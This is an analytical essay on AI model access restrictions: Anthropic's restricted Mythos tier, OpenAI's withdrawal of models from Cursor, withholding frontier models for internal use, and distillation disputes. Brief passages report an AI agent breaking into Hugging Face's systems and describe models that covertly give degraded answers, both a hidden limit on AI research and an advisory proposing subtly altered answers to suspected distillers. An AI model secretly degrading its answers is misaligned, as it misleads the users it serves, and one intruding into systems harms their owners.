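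Access to Mythos has widened more slowly than access to Fable. Anthropic wrote in June that hundreds of thousands of organisations would probably need the most advanced defensive tools. It had invited about 200 by then, or one in a thousand if 200,000 need them. By November, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, security teams and life scientists could apply for access through a verification programme, which is more open than invitation.

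Anthropic expected other companies to have models of the same class within six to twelve months of June. OpenAI reported on 26 June that Sol was competitive with Mythos Preview on ExploitBench, a test of writing exploits, while producing about a third as many tokens. But OpenAI also said that Sol had failed to produce a complete working attack on the Chromium and Firefox browsers by itself. It put its own safeguards on hacking requests and kept a separate tier for vetted security researchers, so a customer who wanted an unrestricted model of this strength had to pass checks at either company. Under the misuse explanation, Anthropic would open Mythos if a developer started selling such a model without checks, since keeping Mythos closed would then protect very little.

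### Which uses stayed closed

The restrictions on biology are the best evidence for the misuse explanation. Drug companies are the kind of large customer that a revenue-seeking developer would most want, but even after the August update, Fable handed off requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design, which made it unusable for professional drug research. Anthropic gave up that income for months before it set up a verification programme for life scientists. It also required customers to let it keep their Fable data for 30 days so it could study jailbreaks, and admitted that it lost business as a result.

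The limit on AI research fits the misuse explanation least well. Building training systems is not in itself an attack on anyone, and the people most likely to ask for help with it are Anthropic's competitors. Anthropic argued that faster AI development is also dangerous, but that danger doesn't depend on which company does the developing, which makes Howard's objection strong. Anthropic also gave up little business by refusing these customers, who accounted for 0.03 per cent of traffic. The limit looks more like a way of protecting a lead, though it may have had other purposes too.

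Cybersecurity is a mixed case, because Anthropic also sells a security product. Claude Security scans a customer's software for flaws and suggests fixes. In June it used models that anyone could buy, such as Opus 4.8, and by November it ran on Mythos 5.2. Security firms that Anthropic has not approved therefore compete with a product built on a model they can't use. Anthropic has not shut out its competitors as a group, since CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks have had access since April and others can apply. The risk is that Anthropic decides on its own competitors' applications.

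### Besanson's model of a restricted tier

In April, when only the Preview existed, Besanson extended the foreclosure model to cover this situation. The extension uses the tier gap, which is the difference in capability between the restricted model and the best one on general sale, as a share of the restricted model's capability. It also uses the share of paying customers who can't get the restricted model. Under Proposition 5, the developer gains more from foreclosure as the gap widens, provided some customers are excluded, and as it excludes more customers, provided there is a gap.

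A developer that sells its own security product can gain market share by denying a partner access to its restricted model, as a hypothetical example shows. Three equally attractive security products, one of them the developer's own, each have a third of the market. The restricted model makes any product built on it 35 per cent more attractive, and market shares are proportional to attractiveness. If the developer and one partner use the model, each gets 36.5 per cent of the market and the excluded firm gets 27 per cent. If the developer excludes the partner as well, its own share rises to 40 per cent.

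The proof of Proposition 5 includes the customers the developer wins for its own product but leaves out the fees the excluded firms would have paid for the better model. If these fees exceed the profit from the new customers, exclusion loses money even though the proposition holds. The developer also wins customers only if the excluded firm competes with it, so Anthropic gains no market share by keeping Mythos from a water company.

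For Mythos, Besanson puts the tier gap in cybersecurity at 0.25 to 0.40, based on the difference between Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.7 on published tests, and the share of customers excluded at 95 per cent. Their product is 0.24 to 0.38, above the 0.2 at which Besanson would have regulators look more closely. The 95 per cent is too low on Besanson's own figures. Anthropic had over 300,000 business customers and Besanson counts about 12 partners, so by number it excluded more than 99.9 per cent. A weakness of the measure is that this share stays above 99.9 per cent even with 200 partners, although the wider access made a large difference to the power and water companies among them.

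Since Fable 5 came out, the gap between the model tiers has varied by use. Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2 score almost the same on a test of scientific research tasks (75.3 and 74.6 per cent). The gap remains in hacking and some biology, because Fable passes those requests to a weaker model.

Besanson argues that competition in ordinary models doesn't reduce the rents from a restricted tier, which last as long as the developer keeps it closed. This seems too strong, because a rival can build an equally good model, and OpenAI reported coming close on one test within 80 days.

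Besanson judged that Anthropic met all three conditions for a legitimate safety restriction, since it had published its purpose, admitted direct competitors (Google and Microsoft) and promised wider release once safeguards allowed. Under the model, though, a restriction benefits the public only if open access would cause large harm and the restriction prevents much of it. None of the three conditions measures how much harm the restriction prevents.

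### When withholding helps defenders

In *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, first published in July, Commey (2026) tries to measure the effect of a restriction by asking whom it delays. A state agency or a well-funded criminal group may be able to steal a model, distill one or use a foreign equivalent, but a small hospital probably can't. If attackers find substitutes faster than defenders do, the restriction leaves attackers with the better tools for longer.

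In Commey's illustrative baseline, a sophisticated attacker takes about 13 months on average to find a substitute and a defender about 17. After a year, 61 per cent of these attackers and 50 per cent of defenders would have one. Releasing the model at the start would therefore have given the capability to the 39 per cent of these attackers and 50 per cent of defenders who would otherwise still lack it. Release also helps unskilled attackers, who have no other way to get the capability, so this comparison alone isn't enough to decide whether to release. The times are assumptions, and the evidence on how quickly substitutes arrive is indirect. For example, the UK AI Security Institute estimated in July that the leading open-weight models trailed comparable closed ones by four to seven months in cybersecurity.

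Project Glasswing resembles what Commey calls a defender-first window, in which chosen defenders get the model before everyone else. The window works for a defender only if protection is in place before an attacker finds a substitute and before the general release. If defenders deploy protection at a rate μ per year, attackers find substitutes at a rate λ, and the window lasts τ years, the chance of success is

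μ / (μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

With Commey's baseline of μ = 2.5 (about five months to deploy) and λ = 0.95, a six-month window succeeds 60 per cent of the time and a one-year window 70 per cent. No window succeeds more than 72 per cent of the time, because some attackers are faster than defenders. If deployment takes two years on average and attackers need three months, a one-year window succeeds only 11 per cent of the time.

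How quickly flaws are fixed therefore matters at least as much as the length of the window. By June, Anthropic's first partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, and the company wrote that the bottleneck had moved to checking, disclosing and fixing them.

Safeguards can also delay defenders. In July, an AI agent broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face's engineers first tried to analyse the attack with commercial models through APIs, but the models refused because the evidence contained real attack code. The engineers finished the work with GLM 5.2, an open-weight model, on the company's own machines. Hugging Face didn't say whose models had refused, so the incident isn't evidence about Fable, but Fable's classifiers would probably block similar requests.

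Commey compares the defender-first window with permanent control, open weights with removable safeguards, and open weights with almost no safeguards. The window is best in the baseline, slightly ahead of open weights with removable safeguards. Across 2,048 combinations of assumptions, open weights with removable safeguards are best in 44 per cent, the window in 31 per cent, permanent control in 18 per cent and open weights with almost no safeguards in 7 per cent. These shares are not probabilities. Permanent control is best in 32 per cent of cases when Commey allows a wider range of assumptions, and in 8 per cent with a narrower range. Fable 5 does not quite fit any of the four options. It reaches nearly everyone, as open weights do, but Anthropic can monitor it and withdraw it, as it had to in June.

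A developer's own choice may not match any of these rankings. Commey writes the developer's payoff as profit minus the share of the harm that it bears itself. Suppose that share is a tenth. If releasing a model would reduce profit by 10 and total harm by 30, because defenders would be better protected, the developer would lose 10 in profit and avoid only 3 in harm, so it would keep the model closed even though release would be better overall. If releasing would instead increase profit by 10 and total harm by 30, the developer would gain 10 and bear only 3 of the harm, so it would release the model even though keeping it closed would be better overall.

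Anthropic may have restricted access too much and released too widely in the same week of June. Its limit on AI research protected its lead over competitors, while the general release of Fable 5 brought in revenue and left most of the risk of a failed safeguard with the owners of vulnerable software. Making developers liable for more of the harm would discourage them from releasing too widely, but not necessarily from restricting too much, because it is easier to blame a developer for an attack made with its model than for a flaw that an excluded defender never found. To address the second problem, Commey suggests tying the period of restricted access to milestones such as tested patches and protected systems. Anthropic reported in June that its partners had found 10,000 flaws, and a milestone of this kind would count how many they had fixed.

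## OpenAI's withdrawal of its models from Cursor

Anthropic chose who could use Mythos before putting it on general sale, whereas OpenAI's dispute over Cursor concerned an existing customer. For nearly four years, OpenAI had supplied models to Cursor, a coding tool in which programmers choose among models from several AI companies. In August 2026, two weeks after SpaceX bought Cursor, OpenAI announced that it would stop supplying its models to Cursor. It never did so, and in December it signed a new agreement with SpaceX.

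### From the notice to a new agreement

SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, became an AI developer in February 2026 when it absorbed xAI, the maker of the Grok models. In June it agreed to buy Cursor's parent company, Anysphere, for $60 billion in stock, as Nusca (2026) reported in *SpaceX will officially acquire Cursor for $60 billion*, and it completed the purchase on 14 August.

On 28 August OpenAI gave notice and proposed to shut off access on 12 November. In *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX*, it said it could not be confident that SpaceX would keep to its terms of service. As examples, it said that Twitter had broken its contract with OpenAI after Musk bought it, and that Musk had admitted under oath in 2026 that xAI had violated OpenAI's terms by distilling its models. Twitter and xAI are both now part of SpaceX.

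OpenAI's contract with Cursor allowed it to cancel only within a limited time after a change of owner, so it could not wait to see how SpaceX behaved. OpenAI gave the longest notice the contract allowed, 76 days, and kept its existing models available in the meantime, but refused to supply new ones, starting with its next model, Astra.

OpenAI told programmers they could keep using its models in Cursor by entering their own API key and paying OpenAI's usual prices. They could also install Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, as an extension inside Cursor. Cursor co-founder Michael Truell said his company had treated OpenAI's platform as neutral infrastructure for years, according to Crowdfund Insider's *OpenAI Terminates Cursor Collab Following SpaceX Acquisition*.

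When the 12 November deadline came, OpenAI extended it. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build* that the new agreement followed on 2 December. It covers the whole GPT-6 family, including Astra, and adds protections around the use of OpenAI's models and their outputs. SpaceX had renamed Cursor "Grok Build" that week. Cursor therefore never lost the models it already had and was only delayed in getting the new ones.

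### What OpenAI could have gained

Codex competes with Cursor, so OpenAI also had a commercial reason to withdraw its models. The market research firm IDC took this view in *OpenAI’s Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026), arguing that the withdrawal strengthened Codex and turned access to models into a competitive tool.

Whether OpenAI profits from a cut-off depends on how many Cursor users move to Codex. Suppose OpenAI earns a profit of $4 a month on each person who uses its models through Cursor, and $10 on each Codex subscriber. If it cuts off 100 Cursor users, it loses $400 a month, and 40 of them must move to Codex for it to break even. The others can keep working in Cursor with a different model.

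Cursor had plenty of other models to offer. It said that OpenAI's models handled only about 5 per cent of its users' traffic. Since July it had offered Grok 4.5, which it developed with SpaceX's AI division, on every plan. Hours after OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic co-founder Tom Brown said his company planned to provide more compute for Claude models in Cursor, according to a wire report carried by Euronext.

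The 5 per cent figure came from a company that wanted to reassure its customers, and it measures traffic rather than spending. Cursor was one of the largest buyers of other companies' models, so even a small share of its business may have been worth a lot to OpenAI. The figure also predates Astra, which might have attracted more users. Still, a supplier with 5 per cent of a customer's traffic has much less power over that customer than United Shoe had over its lessees.

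### When a supplier favours its own product

A firm can foreclose rivals without refusing to supply them. Besanson builds on work from the 1980s by the economists Steven Salop and David Scheffman, who showed that a firm can profit by raising its rivals' costs without cutting its own prices. Later work found that this strategy can be profitable even when rivals could manage without the firm's input, as Cursor could.

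Besanson's Proposition 1 gives the condition under which an AI company provides rival applications with worse service than its own. Service here means speed, reliability, input limits and features. The condition is

α · m · s_U · [(1 − s_U) + s] > p · ρ · η / q

The table defines the symbols and gives a value for each. Besanson uses the values of α and m for OpenAI and those of p, ρ and η for every company. The other three values are illustrative.

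| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| α | Share of an application's quality that depends on the model's service | 0.75 |
| m | Supplier's profit margin on its own application | 0.5 |
| s_U | Market share of the supplier's application | 0.4 |
| s | Market share of each rival application | 0.05 |
| p | Price of API access | 0.15 |
| ρ | Probability that a rival uses the API | 0.5 |
| η | How strongly that probability responds to the quality of service | 0.5 |
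| q | Quality of service the rivals get, from 0 to 1 | 0.5 |

The left side is what the supplier gains by widening the gap in service. Improving its own application wins customers at a rate of s_U × (1 − s_U) = 0.24, and worsening a rival's application wins them at a rate of s_U × s = 0.02. Multiplying the sum of these rates by α and m gives 0.75 × 0.5 × 0.26 = 0.0975.

The right side is the API revenue the supplier loses when rivals leave. With η at 0.5, service that is 10 per cent worse makes a rival 5 per cent less likely to use the API. The loss is 0.15 × 0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 0.5 = 0.075 for each unit of quality. The gain is larger, so the supplier favours its own application. If the API price doubles to 0.30, the loss rises to 0.15 and the supplier no longer has a reason to favour its own application.

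Nearly all of the gain comes from improving the supplier's own application. Worsening one rival's service brings in only 0.0075, a tenth of the API revenue it puts at risk. With these numbers, a rival would fall behind mostly because the supplier spent more on its own product, which a regulator would find hard to distinguish from ordinary investment.

### Problems with the numbers

The supplier chooses q in the model, so we can't set it to 0.5 directly. Its choice depends on how quickly the cost of better service rises, a parameter Besanson sets at 1. With that and the other values in the table, the supplier would choose a q of about 0.19. The right side of the condition then rises to about 0.20, well above 0.0975, and the supplier would not favour its own application. For the supplier to choose a q of 0.5, the cost parameter must be about 0.135. At that value, doubling the API price still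 removes the incentive, though only narrowly, because the supplier also improves its rivals' service to keep them (q rises to 0.72 and the right side to 0.104).

Besanson estimates that OpenAI's own application would get service 0.20 better than its rivals', but the model doesn't allow a gap that large. In the model, the quality of the supplier's own service is α × m × s_U × (1 − s_U), divided by the cost. Since s_U × (1 − s_U) can't exceed 0.25, the quality of OpenAI's own service could be at most 0.75 × 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.094, and the gap can't exceed that even if rivals get nothing. Besanson presents the figures as a way to rank companies by risk, not as measurements, but the formula doesn't support this one even as an illustration.

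Besanson acknowledges other limits. The values of α and η, among others, were set by judgement, and nobody had systematically measured differences in service when the paper came out in April 2026. The model has a single supplier, so it treats a customer that switches suppliers as one that stops using the API. Besanson also accepts that software for switching between AI models weakens the incentive to discriminate.

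Anthropic's response to the Cursor notice suggests that this omission matters. Its own tool, Claude Code, had 54 per cent of the market for AI programming tools by Besanson's count. Anthropic was therefore close to the share at which a company gains most from favouring its own application, since s_U × (1 − s_U) is largest at a half. Yet it offered Cursor more capacity when OpenAI announced its withdrawal. An AI company that refuses a customer may lose the sale to a competitor, which makes refusal less attractive than in a model with a single supplier.

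Proposition 1 also doesn't predict a complete shutoff. As q falls towards zero, the right side of the condition grows without limit, so the supplier always provides some service. The model describes a company that quietly worsens its rivals' service while still collecting their fees. OpenAI instead announced its decision publicly and offered to maintain its existing service until the end date.

### Contract dispute or foreclosure?

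The timing and outcome both fit OpenAI's explanation. Before the purchase, OpenAI supplied Cursor even though Codex competed with it. Cursor's owner changed in August, and the contract gave OpenAI only a short time to respond. After SpaceX accepted stronger protections, OpenAI restored full access, including to its best model. A company trying to weaken a rival coding tool would have had little reason to do that.

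But the change of owner also strengthened the commercial motive. SpaceX would naturally steer Cursor's users towards Grok, so OpenAI could expect less API revenue from Cursor. In Besanson's terms, that lowers the right side of the condition. The threat to cut Cursor off may also have helped OpenAI get better terms. The public statements about the December agreement don't settle whether it did, because outsiders couldn't tell a higher price for SpaceX from a stricter rule against copying. Personal hostility may also have played a part, since Musk co-founded OpenAI and later sued it, in a lawsuit that failed in May.

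The two explanations overlap because enforcing a ban on distillation also protects OpenAI's lead. OpenAI had better grounds to fear copying than most suppliers, since Musk had admitted to it under oath. But OpenAI was willing to let programmers use their own API keys in Cursor, which would still have put its models' answers into software that SpaceX owned. That exception makes sense if OpenAI was worried about large-scale copying under a bulk contract, though some copying would still have been possible.

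In an earlier case, a supplier acted more openly on competitive grounds. In June 2025 Anthropic cut off most of the Claude capacity it supplied directly to Windsurf, another coding tool, with a few days' notice, amid reports that OpenAI was about to buy Windsurf. Jared Kaplan, an Anthropic co-founder, said that it would be odd to sell Claude to OpenAI and that Anthropic was short of compute. OpenAI's purchase fell through, and Anthropic restored access after Cognition bought Windsurf in July. In August 2025 Anthropic also cut off OpenAI's access to Claude, saying that OpenAI's staff had breached its terms in using it.

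Pipeline Mag's *OpenAI Cutting Off Cursor Shows Who Really Owns Your Coding Tool* (2026) counts Cursor as the second coding tool in fifteen months to lose a family of models because of its buyer. That overstates both cases, since Windsurf's expected buyer never bought it and Cursor kept its models. But in both, supply depended on who owned the coding tool, which the tool's customers can't control. European rules offer them little help. Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI to stop supplying models to Cursor after SpaceX acquisition* that the EU's rules on switching cloud providers protect customers who leave a provider, but not those whose provider stops serving them.

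The Cursor episode is therefore good evidence that a model supplier can threaten a rival's product, but weak evidence for Proposition 1. The most likely explanation is a real dispute about copying, intensified by competition. Without measurements of the service Cursor received, we can't tell whether OpenAI also favoured Codex in less visible ways.

### What an audit would measure

To apply Besanson's test, an auditor would send identical requests through Codex and Cursor and compare response times, failure rates, how much text the model accepts and which tools it can use. Besanson would measure the times within which 50, 95 and 99 per cent of requests finish, which would show a tool that freezes once in every twenty requests even if the average did not.

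The comparison is difficult because a company's own application differs from its API in legitimate ways. Codex may give the model its own instructions or store answers it has already computed. Besanson would make the instructions the same in both channels but keep differences that might themselves be discriminatory, such as privileged access to tools. The auditor would also have to allow for volume discounts, published usage limits and measures against abuse.

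Some Cursor users can reach the same OpenAI model with their own API key, which gives the auditor another comparison. If answers are slower through Cursor's contract than through a personal key in the same editor, Cursor's software is unlikely to be the whole cause. The difference could still come from limits in the contract, so the auditor would need to see its terms.

Release dates are easier to check, because outsiders can record the day each new OpenAI model appears in Codex, the API and Grok Build. OpenAI openly withheld new models from Cursor after its August notice, and the December agreement removed its stated reason for doing so. If new models still reach Grok Build months after they reach Codex, the contract dispute will no longer explain the delay.

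## Keeping the strongest models for use inside the company

OpenAI threatened to stop supplying one customer. A developer could go further and stop selling its strongest model to anyone, using it only for its own research and products while the public buys a weaker one. No leading developer has announced such a policy, but staff at Anthropic and OpenAI already work with models that outsiders can't buy.

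### What a developer gains by not selling

An advantage is worth more when few firms hold it. In the running example, a sole holder earns 2,025, two equal firms earn 1,800 in total and ten earn about 669 in total, so adding firms reduces the total profit as well as each firm's share of it. Stock trading is an extreme case. A firm whose model reads company accounts better than any other can buy an underpriced stock before the price rises. If twenty firms have the same model, their orders push the price up almost at once, leaving little profit for any of them.

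That alone is no reason to keep the model, because a developer might collect the same money through its prices, just as a royalty of 45 a unit earned the holder 2,025. But a developer can't raise its API price that far if competitors sell similar models, and it has to set the price without knowing which customers earn the most from the model.

Selling access also uses chips that the developer could use for its own research. One of the 25 researchers interviewed for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) guessed that $100,000 of compute might do research worth $1 million in salaries. If so, a developer would have to sell that compute for ten times its cost to do equally well. But a company runs its most promising experiments first, so the return falls as more chips go to research, and the argument supports moving only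 some chips away from customers.

In *Cut Off*, written after the restricted release of Mythos, Leicht expected scarce compute and security worries to make access to the best models rare and selective. Leicht argued that cheaper computing would not widen access, because each new frontier model costs more than the last. Anthropic has since cut the price of Mythos and, through Fable, opened most uses of the model to everyone. The forecast has held up better in hacking and some biology, where Anthropic still vets its customers.

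Selling access to a model also helps rivals, who can distill it. Leicht thinks developers can't recover their research costs for long if competitors need only six months to distill each new model. One interviewed researcher expected companies to respond by distilling their strongest models themselves and selling only the smaller copies.

### What 25 researchers expected

In August and September 2025, Field and colleagues asked the researchers whether companies would release models capable of speeding up AI research. Eleven worked or had worked at a leading AI company, nine were academics and five came from other companies or non-profits.

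According to the paper's summary, 17 of the 25 people expected companies or governments to reserve such models increasingly for themselves. In a second count, ten of the 20 people who gave a clear answer expected companies to keep the models, four expected a public release, and six thought it would depend on things such as the company's culture. The two counts don't match even with the six added to the ten, so half is the safer figure.

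| Reason | Points towards | Interviews that mention it |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping an advantage over competitors | Keeping | 12 |
| Limited compute | Keeping | 10 |
| Security, or fear that the capability will spread | Keeping | 6 |
| Need for revenue and investment | Selling | 10 |
| Government intervention | Selling | 7 |
| Business model and culture | Selling | 6 |
| Customers know valuable uses that the developer doesn't | Selling | 4 |
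| Secrets get out anyway | Selling | 3 |

The interviewees' reasons are more informative than their vote, because the group probably took the idea more seriously than most researchers would. Field and colleagues invited 182 people and chose many of them because they had worked on AI systems that improve themselves. Some interviewees expected the government to stop companies from keeping their strongest models to themselves, and one thought the FBI would raid a company that tried. In June 2026, after the interviews, the US government instead restricted two models that their developers wanted to sell.

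### A third of the trading industry

The argument for keeping a model in-house fits trading best. By a rough estimate, the world's trading firms earn $200 billion a year, and the most successful earn as much as $50 billion. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $17 billion, or $68 billion a year at that rate, according to a securities filing that Fortune reported in November. To replace its sales with trading, Anthropic would have to take about a third of what all trading firms earn, which is more than the largest of them earns now.

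Comparing revenue alone overstates the case for selling access, because serving customers takes much more compute than trading. If serving customers used up half of Anthropic's revenue, for example, trading would have to bring in only $34 billion to match what was left. That would still be a sixth of the industry, and Anthropic has no record as a trader.

Anthropic could also sell a model and trade with it at the same time. Withholding the model would increase its trading profits only by keeping the model from other traders, and Anthropic would give up the sales revenue. As long as several developers sell similar models, other traders could buy one nearly as good, so the increase would probably be small.

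A short lead is more useful in drug discovery than in trading. A trading advantage ends when rivals catch up, but a company that finds a drug using a model three months ahead of its rivals' models can patent the drug and keep exclusive rights for years. However, clinical trials also take years, and the company earns nothing from the drug during that time.

Few AI companies could wait that long. A startup founder told Field and colleagues that "holding a model back is expensive" because companies must show growing revenue to raise more money. Anthropic has committed to very large spending on compute and could hardly give up $17 billion a quarter. But investors will eventually want profits as well as growth, and Anthropic made an operating loss in the same quarter. If competition keeps the price of access low, investors could start to push developers towards using their models themselves.

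### Why a narrow lead is the ambiguous case

Big Technology's *When Artificial Intelligence Is Too Valuable To Sell* argues that a developer's best strategy depends on how far ahead it is. A developer with a long lead should sell access at a high markup. If several developers are about equal, each should sell the best products built on its models. A developer with a narrow lead, as the newsletter thinks OpenAI and Anthropic have, may do best to keep its strongest model for itself and build products that competitors can't match.

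A narrow lead is harder to judge because it doesn't by itself favour either selling access or keeping the model. In the running example, suppose the leader's model lets a firm make a product for 10 a unit, and the best other model on sale lets it do so for 15. If the leader sells access to competing manufacturers, it can charge them at most 5 a unit. The product then sells for 15, buyers take 85 units and the leader earns 425. If the leader keeps the model and makes the product itself, it can sell just below 15, win the whole market and earn about the same 425.

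Whether the leader earns more by keeping the model or by selling access depends on how good it is at making the product and how loyal its buyers are. Businesses that would buy access often know their own trade better than an AI developer does. If the product costs the leader 13 to make instead of 10, it earns 170 by keeping the model, which is 255 less than by selling access. But the leader can keep earning from its product after rivals catch up. Suppose they do so after one quarter and the price of access falls to cost. A leader that sold access then earns nothing more. A leader that kept the model and has 85 customers who would each pay 1 extra to avoid switching earns 85 a quarter, and makes up the 255 in three more quarters.

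A developer with a long lead would lose money throughout that lead if it kept its strongest model for internal use. If it had no lead, it would have no better model to withhold. With a moderate lead, whether withholding is profitable depends on how loyal customers are and how skilled the developer is in other industries, both of which are hard to know in advance.

The lead is currently narrow, even over models that anyone can download. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the lag by finding the day a publicly available closed model first reached an open-weight model's score on a common index.

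| Open-weight model | Days behind when its weights came out | Days behind on 3 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 71 | not given |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 130 | not given |
| Kimi K3 | 95 | not given |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64 | 93 |
| Amazon Ergo | 175 | 177 |

Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was the best open-weight model in December. Its score matched that of Claude Fable 5.1, released about three months earlier. The lag depends partly on when it is measured, because it grows daily until someone publishes a better open-weight model. The lag also varies by subject. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, found a gap about twice as long for hacking skills.

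A customer who could no longer buy Claude could run a model about three months behind it in ability, or buy from Google or OpenAI. Anthropic would lose the sale while denying the customer very little. This is a reason not to reserve general-purpose models for internal use, though a weaker one for hacking, where the substitutes are further behind.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has also rejected the idea in public. In an interview quoted by the newsletter Big Technology, he said "I want to put that in everyone's hands" and called the concentration of power through AI terrifying. This promise doesn't bind the company, but it would make a reversal embarrassing. Big Technology considers full withholding unlikely, partly because it would destroy API revenue just as OpenAI and Anthropic prepare to go public.

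### The dispute over distillation

How much a developer gains by keeping its model from rivals depends on how much those rivals learn from its answers, and the US and Chinese governments disagree about that. In a joint cybersecurity advisory on 8 September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens from American models since late 2024. They said the companies used resellers that hide a customer's identity and bought premium subscriptions in bulk for teams of developers to share. They called distillation the core of these companies' strategy, and said DeepSeek's well-known training cost of $5.6 million is misleading because it leaves out the value of the distilled data.

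China's Ministry of Commerce replied the next day that the accusation was groundless and that distillation was a neutral technique American companies also used, according to *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times. The ministry threatened to retaliate if Washington used distillation as a pretext for suppressing Chinese companies. ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026) quotes a Foreign Ministry spokesperson who credited China's progress to "high-level technological self-reliance".

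Chen and Li complain that the agencies gave no evidence, but Chinese researchers have described the practice in their own papers. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters report, draws on more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents. In one 2024 paper, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model and turned them into 10,750 bilingual examples for training one of Alibaba's Qwen models. A few published experiments make it hard to deny that Chinese developers learn from American models, but they don't prove a secret campaign on the scale the agencies describe.

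Accounts differ on how much distillation has helped Chinese models catch up. A US official told Reuters that Washington sees it as the main reason. Two people familiar with Chinese developers said it was one factor alongside better engineering, algorithms and data.

The dates suggest that distillation can't fully explain Kimi K3's abilities. The agencies say that Moonshot trained it partly on answers from Claude Fable 5. But *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) described Kimi K3 as a capable coding model on 21 August, when Fable 5 had been on sale for less than eight weeks in total. Moonshot probably used Fable's answers to refine a model it had largely built, though the agencies say it had also copied older Claude and GPT models.

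A developer that stopped selling its best model would lengthen its lead considerably if the US official is right, but would give up the revenue for a small gain if the people close to the Chinese developers are right. Developers also have cheaper defences, such as identity checks. The agencies recommend that companies subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers, which resembles the hidden limit on AI research for which Anthropic apologised in June. A wrongly suspected customer would get worse answers without knowing it.

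### What developers have held back so far

The best evidence of withholding is the time between a model's first use inside a company and its release. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, studied Anthropic's research and charted when most employees could use each model. Brinton uses that chart in *If it's not safe for the public* to calculate that between late February and late September 2026 the employees' best model was about 5 points ahead of the best public one on an index of capabilities. According to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), 8 points on the research group Epoch AI's index correspond to about four months. If the two scales match, Anthropic's staff were about two and a half months ahead of its customers.

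The gap between internal use and outside release varied by model. Most employees had an early version of Mythos by late February, about six weeks before the first outside partners and more than three months before Fable 5 went on sale. OpenAI's gap for Astra may have been shorter. Willison noticed that AI spending by OpenAI's researchers jumped in late July and guessed that they had just got Astra. The public could use it by early September.

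Delay alone doesn't show that a company is hoarding its model. OpenAI spent six months testing and improving GPT-4 before releasing it in 2023, which is longer than any of these gaps. But a model can now do much more for the company before its release. Thibault Sottiaux, the head of Codex, said Astra was "probably our biggest competitive advantage" while outsiders couldn't use it, and that it let OpenAI ship some products about six months early (quoted in Liberty 2026, *Living One Model Ahead*). Sottiaux was promoting a model that OpenAI had just begun to sell, so six months may be an overestimate.

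OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in September, reports that by mid-August AI agents did 3.1 workdays of work for each workday of the research staff, and the median researcher used more than $600 of AI a day at API prices. A November follow-up, also called *Research acceleration* (2026), put the median at $2,400 a day in October. Agents completed 46 per cent of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) adds that the heaviest users spent up to $23,000 a day, and that agents still failed 75 per cent of the time at writing the complex code that serves models to users.

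The median researcher uses $2,400 of AI a day, or about $550,000 over a year of 230 working days. At that rate, a research staff of 2,000 would use about $1.1 billion a year, less than 2% of the $68 billion a year that Anthropic earns from customers. The average is probably well above the median, and the estimate excludes the chips that run the agents' experiments. Even so, agents working for researchers don't yet seem to use enough compute to force a developer to turn customers away.

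OpenAI does have other uses for its chips inside the company, though. On 7 August it restricted research on Astra after finding signs that the model might have dangerous hacking skills. Over the following week, the computing power used by the Astra-class training runs in its figures fell by 59 per cent, but runs on other models took up about 85 per cent of what was freed. This supports the interviewees' view that compute is valuable in research, but it doesn't show that research is worth more than sales, because the figures don't cover the chips that serve customers.

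Some employees would keep the strongest models inside the company for safety reasons. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reports, based on more than two dozen sources, that many staff at the two companies no longer think their most capable models can be released safely. They are debating whether to reserve future models for internal use or not train them at all. A company that chose internal use for this reason would also gain the commercial advantage of exclusivity.

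There is little evidence that developers have moved into other industries to use models they won't sell. Anthropic has bought Coefficient Bio, which could help it look for drugs, but it also sells its models to other drug researchers. Safe Superintelligence, co-founded by OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, is rumoured to use its own models to trade, but this is unconfirmed.

Two writers have proposed rules to narrow the gap between internal and public models. Brinton would let companies use only publicly released models for their own research. Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, builds on a suggestion by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that a developer should wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to help build a stronger one. Patel would also require the model to have been public for at least 90 days first.

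Patel's rule would remove the interviewees' most common reason for keeping models internal, since a company could no longer use an unreleased model to speed up work on the next one. The company could still use it for trading or drug discovery. But if a model were too dangerous to release, the developer would have to choose between releasing it anyway and not using it to build its successor. Someone would also have to check which models researchers use, since customers can't see this.

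### Does AI tend towards monopoly?

How long a company could profit from withholding its best models depends on how long it can stay ahead. Those who expect a monopoly argue that, as AI does more of the work of AI research, the developer with the best model would improve its models fastest and so extend its lead. One former researcher at a leading company told Field and colleagues that the first developer to reach that point could gain permanent control over AI's future. Six of the 25 interviewees raised concerns about the concentration of power.

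This feedback gives a developer an advantage over its rivals only if it keeps its best model inside the company, because selling the model would give them the same research assistant. Fable 5's limit on AI research was a partial version of this restriction.

Others expect the models to become interchangeable. Developers buy similar chips, train on similar data and hire from one another, and AI systems that do research may well find the same improvements at each company. Buyers would then choose by price, and prices would fall towards the cost of running the models. Cloutier and colleagues describe a widespread fear that the leading companies' profit margins would shrink in this way. A developer could still earn something extra from a familiar brand or from data about how people use its products.

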